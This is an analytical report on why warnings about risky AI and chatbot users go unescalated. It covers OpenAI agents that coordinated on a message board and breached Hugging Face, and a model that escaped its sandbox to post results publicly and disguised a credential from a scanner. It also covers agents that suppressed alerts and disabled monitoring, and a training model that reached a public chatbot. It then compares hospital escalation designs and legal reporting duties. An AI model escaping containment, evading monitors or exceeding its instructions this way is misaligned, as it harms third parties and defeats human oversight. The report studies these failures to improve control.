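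| 5 to 7 July | Leaders knew about the compromised server, but not the message board | Failure to pass on earlier findings |
| 8 to 18 July | No internal alert that OpenAI has described | Failure to detect |
| From 19 July | An alert led to an investigation and a shutdown | Detection worked, but after the breach |

"Failure to escalate" is partly an inference. OpenAI says its leaders didn't know about the message board in early July, but someone below them may have tried to raise it. If so, the fault would lie with whoever that person told.

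The failures in the two periods are probably connected. Leaders who had heard about the message board would have had a good reason to turn on more monitoring before restarting the tests on 7 July, and that monitoring might have prevented the detection failure. But monitoring added in July couldn't have fixed the earlier failure to pass on what people saw in May.

OpenAI accepts both explanations to some extent. In its blog post, it admits that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident, and that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have", which, unlike "should have", does not concede that someone made a mistake.

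Journalists have emphasised different parts of the story. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, focused on the inadequate monitoring and the week in which OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also based its criticism on the sequence of dates. These accounts are compatible, since Forlini wrote mostly about the period after 8 July and the others about the weeks before it.

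### Employees who had asked for more monitoring

OpenAI may have been warned about the lack of monitoring. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from 29 September. According to that report, two employees had emailed top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to run as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security protocols.

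If this is accurate, the warning reached people with the authority to act, and they rejected it. It would also mean that the monitors were missing partly because of a decision, which makes it harder to treat the detection failure as purely technical.

The complaint is well supported because the Times saw the messages. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. It is also uncertain whether the emails concerned the tests that led to the breach. They were about models OpenAI was preparing to release, while the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal prototype. A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was later released, so the emails could have applied to some of the same testing.

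California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the breach the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents". No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

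The 80 incidents suggest that OpenAI had many opportunities to learn that its agents were escaping. But if staff often saw escapes that harmed nobody, the June alert would have been harder to tell apart from the rest. How far the figure supports either point depends largely on how many of the 80 OpenAI knew about in June, because it found some only when it searched its records later.

The lawsuit also gives a reason to doubt that better monitors will be enough. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta points out that OpenAI reported in October that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A person who notices something strange and can get a manager to listen provides some protection against that.

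### What the outside investigators could examine

The independent investigation is of little help in understanding the missed warnings. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

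OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting. The June alert fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators were studying what the agents did, and OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope. The investigators spent most of their time on 7 to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts they read came from those seven days. They had no opportunity to check OpenAI's technical report before it came out.

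OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says the text notes any other removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their choices about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

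In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident. That may be too strong, since METR got far more access than outside researchers usually do. But OpenAI's account is still the only one of the human decisions in May, June and early July, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in how they look.

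OpenAI said in August that it was separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. No findings from that review appear to be public. OpenAI's later disclosures mostly cover what the agents did and how well the new monitors work. SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, a Vietnamese news report from early October, describes a search of about 50 petabytes of data, which OpenAI expects to take months. The search could uncover more incidents, but records of the agents' activity won't show why the on-call staff let the test continue.

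The internal messages of the team that saw the agents in May and the incident notes from 27 June would be much more useful. The messages would show whether the team tried to tell anyone, and the notes should show what the responders knew and who took their advice. The California lawsuit may eventually make some of these records public.

### A model that OpenAI did pause

OpenAI reacted differently to the long-horizon model described earlier, which it withdrew from internal use after several incidents.

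In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark and had been told to post its results only to OpenAI's Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for a public post on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting around its sandbox restrictions and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the results and used them. In another, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it, and told the user why in its comments.

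OpenAI described this on 20 July and wrote that it had restored access several weeks earlier, so the pause probably came before the June alert or overlapped with the missed warnings. Some people at OpenAI already considered a sandbox escape serious enough to withdraw a model around the time others were letting a test continue.

Several things may explain the difference. The long-horizon model was in limited use under monitoring, so somebody had the job of watching it, and one of its escapes left a public post that was hard to ignore. Nobody had asked it to attack anything, so evading a security control stood out more than it would have in ExploitGym. Pausing it was also less disruptive, because only a small group of internal users was affected. Stopping a safety test could delay a release, which the executives in the Times report apparently didn't want.

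The case doesn't prove that OpenAI's escalation worked well, because the company hasn't said how many incidents it took before someone ordered the pause, how long that took or who made the decision. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It also reported no serious evasion since restoring access.

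OpenAI presents the episode as a success for its usual approach of giving a few people access to a model, watching for problems and fixing them before expanding access. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he left in 2026, criticises this approach in an essay summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He argues that the company fixes problems only after they emerge, which more or less guarantees failures. The long-horizon case supports OpenAI, if OpenAI's description is accurate, because the first failures were fairly small and people acted on them. Robinson's criticism fits the Hugging Face case better, because OpenAI fixed each fault as it appeared until one affected another company.

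### The delay in telling Australia

Another of OpenAI's 2026 incidents bears on how quickly a company should tell outsiders. In June, an OpenAI agent reportedly accessed a portal connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and informed the Australian government on 10 September. These dates are less well documented than the Hugging Face timeline, but if they are right, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

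OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the same day it found the matching credentials. But Hugging Face had already made that emergency public, and its staff could confirm the link almost immediately. The Australian access seems to have been much less serious. SGGP describes the site as a health statistics portal, which may hold nothing private.

OpenAI also had many other cases to sort through. It has notified more than 100 organisations about unusual activity by its agents, and it stresses that a notice doesn't necessarily mean any systems were compromised. Staff may have needed time to check what the agent did and to find the right official to contact. Too many premature notices, like too many false flags, could leave security teams searching for intrusions that never happened.

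Those grounds would easily justify a few days of checking, but several weeks would be harder to defend. OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning and corrected it later. Until OpenAI warned them, Australian officials who hadn't noticed the access had no reason to check their own logs, though doing so might have settled the question faster than OpenAI could.

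## Designs that make escalation reliable, and how they have been tested

In both OpenAI cases, someone read the flags and saw at least part of the danger, but the response then failed. An organisation can try to prevent that by changing who reads a flag, how soon they must answer, who else may object, or what happens if nobody decides. Most of the evidence on such designs comes from hospitals, because patients deteriorate often enough for researchers to count the deaths. A chatbot company could run a new procedure for years without learning whether it had prevented an attack.

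### Fixed triggers

A hospital's written criteria for calling its emergency team are an example of a fixed trigger. Staff don't have to argue that a patient looks ill, so this design should help with cases that someone examines but doesn't escalate.

Ken Hillman and other Australian researchers tested hospital emergency teams in the MERIT trial, published in 2005. They randomly chose 12 of 23 hospitals to set up teams and spent four months preparing the staff. Staff were supposed to call the team if, for example, a patient's pulse fell below 40 or rose above 140, or if they were just worried. The other 11 hospitals carried on as before. Over the next six months, about 5.3 of every 1,000 admissions to the hospitals with teams led to a cardiac arrest, an unexpected death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The figure for the other hospitals was 5.9, and the difference could easily be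 due to chance.

The triggers did lead staff to make more emergency calls, with 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with teams and 3.1 in the others. But among the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. MERIT is therefore good evidence that giving staff a list of triggers doesn't achieve much by itself. It provides little evidence about what would happen if staff followed the list every time.

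Later research is more favourable but less rigorous. In 2009, Jack Chen and colleagues reanalysed the MERIT data and found fewer cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths in hospitals where a larger share of calls came early, but well-run hospitals might both call earlier and lose fewer patients. In 2015, Ritesh Maharaj and colleagues combined 29 studies and found that adults in hospitals with emergency teams had about a third fewer cardiac arrests and 13% fewer deaths. Most of those studies only compared results before and after a hospital introduced its team.

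A trigger is useful only if two people would read it the same way. A pulse above 140 meets that standard, but two reviewers could disagree about what counts as "credible and imminent risk". A chatbot company could write a more concrete trigger, such as "the user describes a real building and claims to have a gun". That rule would also flag some people writing fiction, much as hospital triggers keep flagging patients whose readings are always abnormal.

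### A team that filters the alerts

A different remedy for flags that nobody reads is to make reading them someone's main job. The US health company Kaiser Permanente did this in a programme that Gabriel Escobar and colleagues described in 2020. Software at 21 Californian hospitals estimated each ward patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. Alerts went to specially trained nurses working remotely instead of directly to ward staff. The remote nurse read the patient's record and, if the alert looked right, phoned the hospital's rapid response nurse and followed a set script. The rapid response nurse then examined the patient and spoke to the doctor.

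Kaiser introduced the programme at different hospitals at different times, so the researchers could compare patients who crossed the risk threshold under the programme with similar patients at hospitals that hadn't started yet. Across nearly 44,000 hospital stays in which patients crossed the threshold, those covered by the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but they hadn't assigned the starting dates at random, and other improvements in care over the same years could explain part of the result. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of the software from the effects of the nurses, the script and the training.

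Two earlier trials at a hospital in St Louis suggest that sending an alert to someone on the ward isn't enough. Thomas Bailey and colleagues reported in 2013 that alerts to ward nurses made no measurable difference to patients. A year later, Marin Kollef and colleagues published a trial with 571 patients in which the alerts went to rapid response nurses instead. Those patients went home about a day sooner but were no less likely to die or need intensive care.

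The main drawback of this design is the staff it requires. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post day and night takes more than four full-time people, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. Kaiser could share these staff among 21 hospitals, but a single hospital couldn't. The design also adds a handover, which is another point where a case can be lost.

A better filter would have changed nothing in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI's reviewers had already picked out the user's posts.

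### Asking for a prompt answer

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, flags hospital patients who may have sepsis. The doctor or nurse practitioner has to open the alert and either dismiss it or confirm that they suspect sepsis. This makes it harder to leave a flag unanswered, and the system records how long they took to answer.

In a 2022 study of five hospitals, Roy Adams and colleagues examined 6,877 sepsis patients whom the software had flagged before anyone ordered antibiotics. After adjustment, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, a relative reduction of about 19%. In a companion study, Katharine Henry and colleagues found that clinicians had evaluated 89% of the alerts, which is remarkably high given how often clinicians override medication alerts.

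The comparison has a serious weakness, because the hospitals didn't decide at random which alerts clinicians would confirm quickly. Suppose 10% of patients with obvious sepsis die and 20% of those with puzzling symptoms die, whatever the software does. If obvious cases make up 80% of the quickly confirmed alerts and half of the rest, the death rate will be 12% in the first group and 15% in the second. Quick confirmation would seem to save three patients in a hundred even though it had no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but hospital records don't contain a good measure of how puzzling a patient looked to the doctor. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the software.

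In 2024, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published a trial of sepsis alerts with more than 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The software ran on every ward from the start, but staff on each ward saw its alerts only after a randomly chosen date. Patients were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts. The software used three signs (low blood pressure, fast breathing and confusion), so responding to alerts can help even when the detector is simple.

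Robert Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied a Stanford hospital where an alert went to the nurse and the doctor at the same time and prompted them to discuss the patient. They compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should otherwise be nearly identical. Those above it were about 10 percentage points less likely to need an emergency call or intensive care, or to have a cardiac arrest, although the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 20 points.

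Required answers take up clinicians' time, and people who must answer too many will start clicking whatever closes the window. The design also doesn't help when a decision-maker answers promptly but wrongly.

### A way round the hierarchy

In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills died of sepsis in a London hospital. Her parents had told staff they were worried, but the doctors didn't move her to intensive care in time, and a coroner found that an earlier move would probably have saved her. Her parents then campaigned for a right to a second opinion.

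The National Health Service (NHS) in England began introducing Martha's Rule in 2024 and extended it to all acute hospitals in 2025. Under the rule, staff must ask patients every day how they feel and record the answers. Patients, their families and any member of staff can call in a different team at any hour if they think the patient's own team isn't responding.

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the NHS counted 4,906 calls, most of them from families, and 241 of these led to what it classed as potentially life-saving interventions. That is about one call in 20, a far higher precision than that of the invented chatbot detector. Many of the other calls exposed delays or misunderstandings, so they may still have been useful. These figures have no comparison group. Some of the 241 patients would probably have received the same treatment a few hours later, and the NHS can't know how many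 families were worried but didn't call.

Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes, even if they never call the doctor. Sarah Rossetti and colleagues built software that turned these habits into a risk score and showed it to the whole care team, so a nurse's worry could reach the doctor without the nurse having to challenge anybody. In an American trial published in 2025, they randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the score or not. Patients on the units with the score had a 36% lower risk of death during their stay. They also had more unplanned transfers to intensive care, as one would expect if doctors were acting on concerns they would otherwise have missed.

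For a chatbot company, a second channel would address cases where reviewers escalate and senior staff refuse, but it has to lead to somebody who can act quickly. The second team in an English hospital can examine the patient and recommend treatment on the spot. A committee that meets weekly can't do much about a threat made the day after its meeting. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board-level Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices. The existence of these bodies doesn't mean that an on-call responder could take a disputed alert to either of them at night.

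### Planted test cases

Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a stored picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. Whether the screener reports the weapon or misses it, the machine then shows that it was a test. Screeners get feedback that real bags almost never provide, and they see weapons often enough to keep expecting them. The airport also gets a detection rate for each screener.

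The best-established benefit of planted images is that they measure how well screeners detect threats. In 2007, for example, Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues used them to show that computer training had improved screeners' detection on the job. It is much harder to prove that planted images make screeners better at finding real bombs, because real bombs are so rare. A high score can also be misleading, because planted images test only the person looking at the screen. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests also covered body scanners and hand searches, so the X-ray screeners weren't to blame for every failure.

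A review team could plant fictional accounts in its queue, as the researchers did with mammograms. In the invented chatbot example, adding 20 planted cases to the week's 1,009 flags would raise the share of dangerous-looking accounts from 0.9% to 2.8%. The extra work would lengthen the average time to finish a flag from 1.8 to about 2.4 hours. After ten weeks, the company would have 200 results, enough to estimate the reviewers' detection rate to within about 6 percentage points.

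With 20 planted cases and 9 real ones, reviewers would soon realise that an account that looked dangerous was a test about two times in three. The company would therefore have to require them to handle every case the same way until someone outside the team revealed which were planted. That person would also have to stop the planted cases before they reached the police.

Planted cases can test AI oversight in the same way. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was adding tripwires and automated probes to its research systems, partly to check regularly that its controls work. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models also continually try to reach the internet, break out of their sandboxes or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. These exercises test the containment and perhaps the detectors. To test the people, OpenAI would need to page a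 real responder with a convincing fake alert at three in the morning and check whether the run is stopped.

### Limits on each reviewer's load

None of this helps if reviewers have more flags than they can read. One danger of running many agents together is that oversight becomes saturated faster than people can intervene, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government.

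In their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, Google's engineers published a limit of two incidents per engineer in a 12-hour shift. They had found that a typical incident took about six hours to deal with, including the repair and the written review afterwards. A company that leaves out this follow-up work and counts only the minutes a reviewer spends on the screen will set its limit far too high.

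A limit also needs a rule for flags that exceed it. U.S. Bank capped its alerts and left the rest uninvestigated. A company that runs AI agents can do better by running fewer of them until the reviewers catch up. That is expensive, and the teams whose work stops will complain, but the people who want to run the agents bear the cost.

Overlapping alerts are a particular problem when each has a deadline. If severe alerts arrive at random, one a day on average, the chance that a second will arrive within half an hour of the first is about 2%. At one an hour, the chance is 39%, and a single responder will often face two deadlines at once.

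### Pausing by default

A default action is what happens if no person decides in time. In the designs above, an undecided case usually stays where it is, so if it involves a patient or an AI agent, the danger continues. A default can instead trigger a protective action when nobody decides.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) introduced an escalation rule for AI agents on 18 August. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators, which read the agent's reasoning and the record of what it did. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If the problem looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively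 that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule requires responders to have a reason to let a run continue, whereas previously they needed a reason to stop it. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is in the first half-hour. Under the new rule, the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June couldn't have called the alert false, because it was true. They would have had to pause the test if somebody had classed the alert as severe, but scanning by agents whose task is to attack software might not have been classed that way.

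Whether half an hour is short enough depends on how fast the agents work. If the alert takes the full 30 minutes to go out and the responders then take their full 30 minutes, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system finds the problem. That is much quicker than OpenAI's response on 19 July, but still long enough for an agent to do damage.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely. The company requires it for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of its stronger Astra models with tools. False alarms can also interrupt experiments, though a paused experiment can usually restart.

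### The plan behind the rule

A deadline won't help if nobody knows whose it is. OpenAI's technical report described a protocol that the company was adding to its existing plan for AI safety incidents, and much of it was still in the future tense:

- A list of triggers would set out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and how severe each is. Examples include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised contact between agents.
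- The same process would handle concerns from employees and alerts from software.
- The plan would name the teams that must take part in each response.
- It would also settle who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The provision about employees is the most relevant to what went wrong in May. A written trigger for "unauthorised contact between agents" would have given the team that saw the message board a reason to report it and somewhere to send the report.

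Rules on restarting tests also matter. If someone other than the people who fixed the server had needed to approve restarting the tests in July, that person might have asked what else the agents had been doing. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, or from there to the public. That review applies to bigger decisions than restarting a single test.

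In August, the responders could end an experiment themselves, and OpenAI was building a system to end evaluations if the people it paged didn't answer within a short period. In the long term, OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Its *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool announced on 9 November as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on critical safety incidents, which covers triage, investigation, response and reporting to outsiders.

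### The first public test of the 30-minute rule

On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions. It was working on an information-search task without internet access, but it could still reach a service that looks up web addresses, and it used this service to send questions to a public chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

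As described earlier, a flag was raised within 15 minutes and a human reviewed it promptly. But the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the kill switch failed.

If OpenAI paged the responders when the monitors raised the flag, their half-hour deadline passed about 45 minutes after the breach. The run stopped about two hours after that deadline. The responders may have tried to stop it by hand and failed, they may have kept investigating past the deadline, or the alert may not have counted as severe. The rule is meant to prevent long investigations of a live run, though Business Today presents the team's ability to investigate during the run as an advantage.

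This was one fairly mild incident, but it shows that the mechanism behind a default action can fail. A company should test its stop mechanism on real runs, without warning, as often as a hospital tests its emergency generator. The default should also apply when monitoring stops sending signals, since some of OpenAI's agents had reportedly managed to suppress alerts. Requiring a run to keep receiving a signal to continue is safer than relying on somebody to stop it.

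OpenAI's leaders then went much further than the rule requires and stopped all use of the company's most capable models. Before restarting, they required more attack testing and confirmation that the gap was closed. That is a clearer standard than any OpenAI has described for the July restart.

The monitors may have missed something that weekend, and a 30-minute limit doesn't help if no alert goes out. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce AI found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI hadn't replied to questions about it.

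OpenAI's public, timed rule appears to be unusual among AI companies. That August, by contrast, its main competitor, Anthropic, saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both positions are about pausing development rather than responding to single alerts, so they don't show which company would stop a misbehaving agent sooner.

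Some lawyers want to build the default into the agents' permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software check each of an agent's acts against legal instruments written beforehand, and that the responsible person be able to revoke the agent's authority. This could work faster than any on-call team. But a rule written in advance may fail in situations its author didn't foresee, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

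### Independence, written reasons and audits

Three other designs sound sensible, but nobody seems to have tested them on teams that review risk flags. Experiments in other fields give some idea of what to expect from each.

The first design keeps the decision away from people with a commercial interest in it. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came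 from independence alone.

Referral decisions would be better made by someone whose pay and promotion depend on neither product launches nor the number of referrals. Keeping sales and public relations out of these decisions doesn't require leaving every decision to investigators, who have a bias of their own because they spend all day reading threats and never meet the families whom police visit by mistake. OpenAI's investigators may still have been right to want more referrals.

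The second design requires a written reason for every refusal. Daniella Meeker and colleagues published a trial in 2016 with 248 clinicians at 47 US practices. Some of the clinicians had to type a justification whenever they prescribed an antibiotic that the patient probably didn't need. The justification went into the patient's record, and if they typed nothing, the record showed that they had given none. Their rate of unnecessary prescribing fell from 23% to 5%. The control group's rate also fell, but by 7 percentage points less.

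These reasons may have worked better than those recorded for medication alerts, most of which were useless, because other people could be expected to read them. But a year after the researchers removed the prompts, unnecessary prescribing in that group had doubled to about 10% and was no longer clearly lower than in the control group.

Requiring a written reason for not referring a flag makes refusing slightly harder than agreeing, so a company should expect more referrals, including more mistaken ones. Some reviewers may also write with a future lawsuit in mind, which would make their reasons less honest.

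In the third design, an independent auditor rechecks a sample of the cases that reviewers escalated but the decision-maker declined. This is more efficient than rechecking the flags that reviewers closed, because a much larger share of the declined cases involve a dangerous user. In the invented example, if the decision-maker refers only about 2 users, 25 escalated cases remain, and about 5 of them involve dangerous users. An auditor who picks 10 of those 25 at random has a 94% chance of including at least one dangerous user.

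Rechecking 10 cases a week might take an auditor a day or two, so this is one of the least time-consuming designs. The auditor should read each case without knowing the earlier decision. If the auditor and the original reviewer often disagree, the company will know that its threshold for escalation depends on who is on duty, even if it never learns which of them was right.

### One procedure for a severe flag

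In the earlier hypothetical case, a flag about a chatbot user who had bought a rifle arrived late on a Friday, and the team's unwritten rule was to close it. A company could instead combine the designs above into one written procedure. Nobody has tested this combination, and the time limits are illustrative.

| Deadline after the flag | Who is responsible | What they must do | What happens if they don't |
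|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Reviewer on duty | Open the case and put their name on it | The software pages the backup reviewer |
| 45 minutes | The same reviewer | Read the surrounding conversation, then escalate or ask a second reviewer to agree to close it | The case escalates |
| 2 hours | Duty decision-maker | Read the conversation, then refer the user to the police or write down a reason for declining | The reviewer refers the user |
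| 24 hours | Safety director | Settle any appeal from a reviewer who disagrees with a refusal | The reviewer refers the user |
| 7 days | Independent auditor | Recheck a random sample of declined cases | The chief executive receives a report of the missed audit |

On that Friday, the flag meets a written trigger for severe cases because the user has described a real place and claims to have a weapon. The software pages Amira, the reviewer on duty, and shows her the passage that set off the flag. She takes the case at 9.10 p.m., reads the user's messages from the past month, and finds no sign that the user is writing a novel or playing a game. At 9.35 she escalates the case to Daniel, the duty decision-maker, and attaches the conversation and a summary.

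Daniel works for the safety department and has no role in sales, policy or public relations. He can phone a lawyer and a mental health specialist, but they can only advise him. He has until 11 p.m. to decide. If he thinks the messages are a fantasy, he writes down why and sets a date for another look at the account. Amira can then appeal to the safety director. If Daniel's phone is off, Amira refers the user herself at 11 p.m., and nobody can later blame her for acting without permission. If the user had written that he was on his way to the building, the procedure would have required her to call the police immediately.

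Referring escalated users to the police by default is a strong step, but it is defensible here because a trained reviewer has already read the conversation. In the invented example, about 26% of escalated users are dangerous, which is far above the earlier 1% threshold and slightly above the 25% threshold that would apply if a missed attack were only three times as bad as a false referral. If reviewers passed on so many false flags that only 7% of escalated users were dangerous, the default would still meet the 1% threshold but not the 25% one. The company should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy before adopting the default.

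For a severe alert about an AI agent, the default would be to pause it. Software could do this without a person, so the deadlines could be minutes instead of hours.

Staffing the reviewer, backup reviewer and decision-maker roles day and night would take about 13 full-time people. The backup and the decision-maker could be on call at home, which costs less.

The company could test the procedure by planting a fictional case on a Friday evening and timing each step. In one drill, the decision-maker should deliberately not answer the phone.

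## Legal duties to report, and the problem of over-reporting

If a chatbot company's own policy is all that requires it to refer dangerous users, it could adopt all of those designs and drop them a year later. For some kinds of danger, the law removes that choice. US banks must report suspicious transactions, online services must report child sexual abuse material, and many American psychotherapists must act when a patient threatens to kill someone. These laws get organisations to report, but it is less certain that anyone can use all the reports.

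### What the existing duties require

eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* covers transactions of at least $5,000 at US banks. A bank must file a suspicious-activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is evading the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose and that it can't reasonably explain. It must file within 30 days of first detecting the relevant facts, or within 60 if it has no suspect. In urgent cases, it must also telephone the police immediately.

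The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, and protects it from being sued for filing one. A wilful failure to report can bring a civil fine of up to $100,000, before adjustment for inflation, and up to five years in prison. Penalties are much larger when a bank's whole system is inadequate, as U.S. Bank's was.

In the United States, an online service's duty to report depends on knowledge instead of suspicion. Under *Reporting requirements of providers*, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it "as soon as reasonably possible" to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. If the evidence instead suggests that someone is planning such an offence, the provider may report it but doesn't have to.

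The U.S. Congress's *REPORT Act* (2024) strengthened this law. It raised the maximum fine for a first offence from $150,000 to $600,000 for smaller providers and $850,000 for larger ones, with fines of up to $1 million for later offences, according to *REPORT Act*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group. Providers can be fined only for knowingly and wilfully failing to report. The law doesn't require them to search for the material, so a company that scans its service takes on more reporting work than one that doesn't.

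Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act imposes a broader duty on hosting services, which store information for their users. A host must promptly inform the authorities of the country concerned if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. If it can't tell which country that is, it can inform the authorities of the country where it is established. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

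Article 18 doesn't require the danger to be imminent, but its scope is unclear. The European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* describes a consultation that ended in January 2026, in which officials were still asking which crimes the article covers under national laws. It is also debatable whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

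The therapist's duty came from a case in which escalating a warning failed to prevent a killing. In August 1969, a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he was rational and let him go, and the psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

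In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger or should have recognised it by the standards of the profession. The state's legislature later limited liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and protected therapists who make reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Other states have their own rules, and some permit therapists to give a warning without requiring it.

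| Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Reason to suspect a crime involving $5,000 or more | 30 days, or 60 without a suspect | Civil fines, and prison if wilful |
| US online services | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | As soon as reasonably possible | Up to $1 million for a repeat offence |
| EU hosting services | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Promptly | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
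| Californian therapists | Serious threat against an identifiable victim | No fixed time | Damages |

US federal law permits online services to report planned violence but does not generally require them to. The Stored Communications Act, 18 U.S.C. 2702, generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of users' communications. One exception allows but does not oblige a provider to disclose them to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay".

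The Act defines a governmental entity as an American one, which may be why OpenAI reportedly sent its information about the Brazilian farmer to the FBI. It is unclear how far the Act covers chatbots, because the user is communicating with the company's own software.

The choice of trigger would matter in a case like Tumbler Ridge. A rule based on California's law for therapists probably wouldn't have required a report, since OpenAI says the user's messages never mentioned the school. The emergency exception is poorly suited to an attack eight months away. Article 18 doesn't apply in Canada, but a similar rule might have required a report, because some employees reportedly suspected a real attack.

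### What mandatory systems produce

US financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts 4.1 million for calendar 2025, with growth of about 8%. Ten institutions filed about 45% of the reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, so a few compliance departments have a large influence on these totals.

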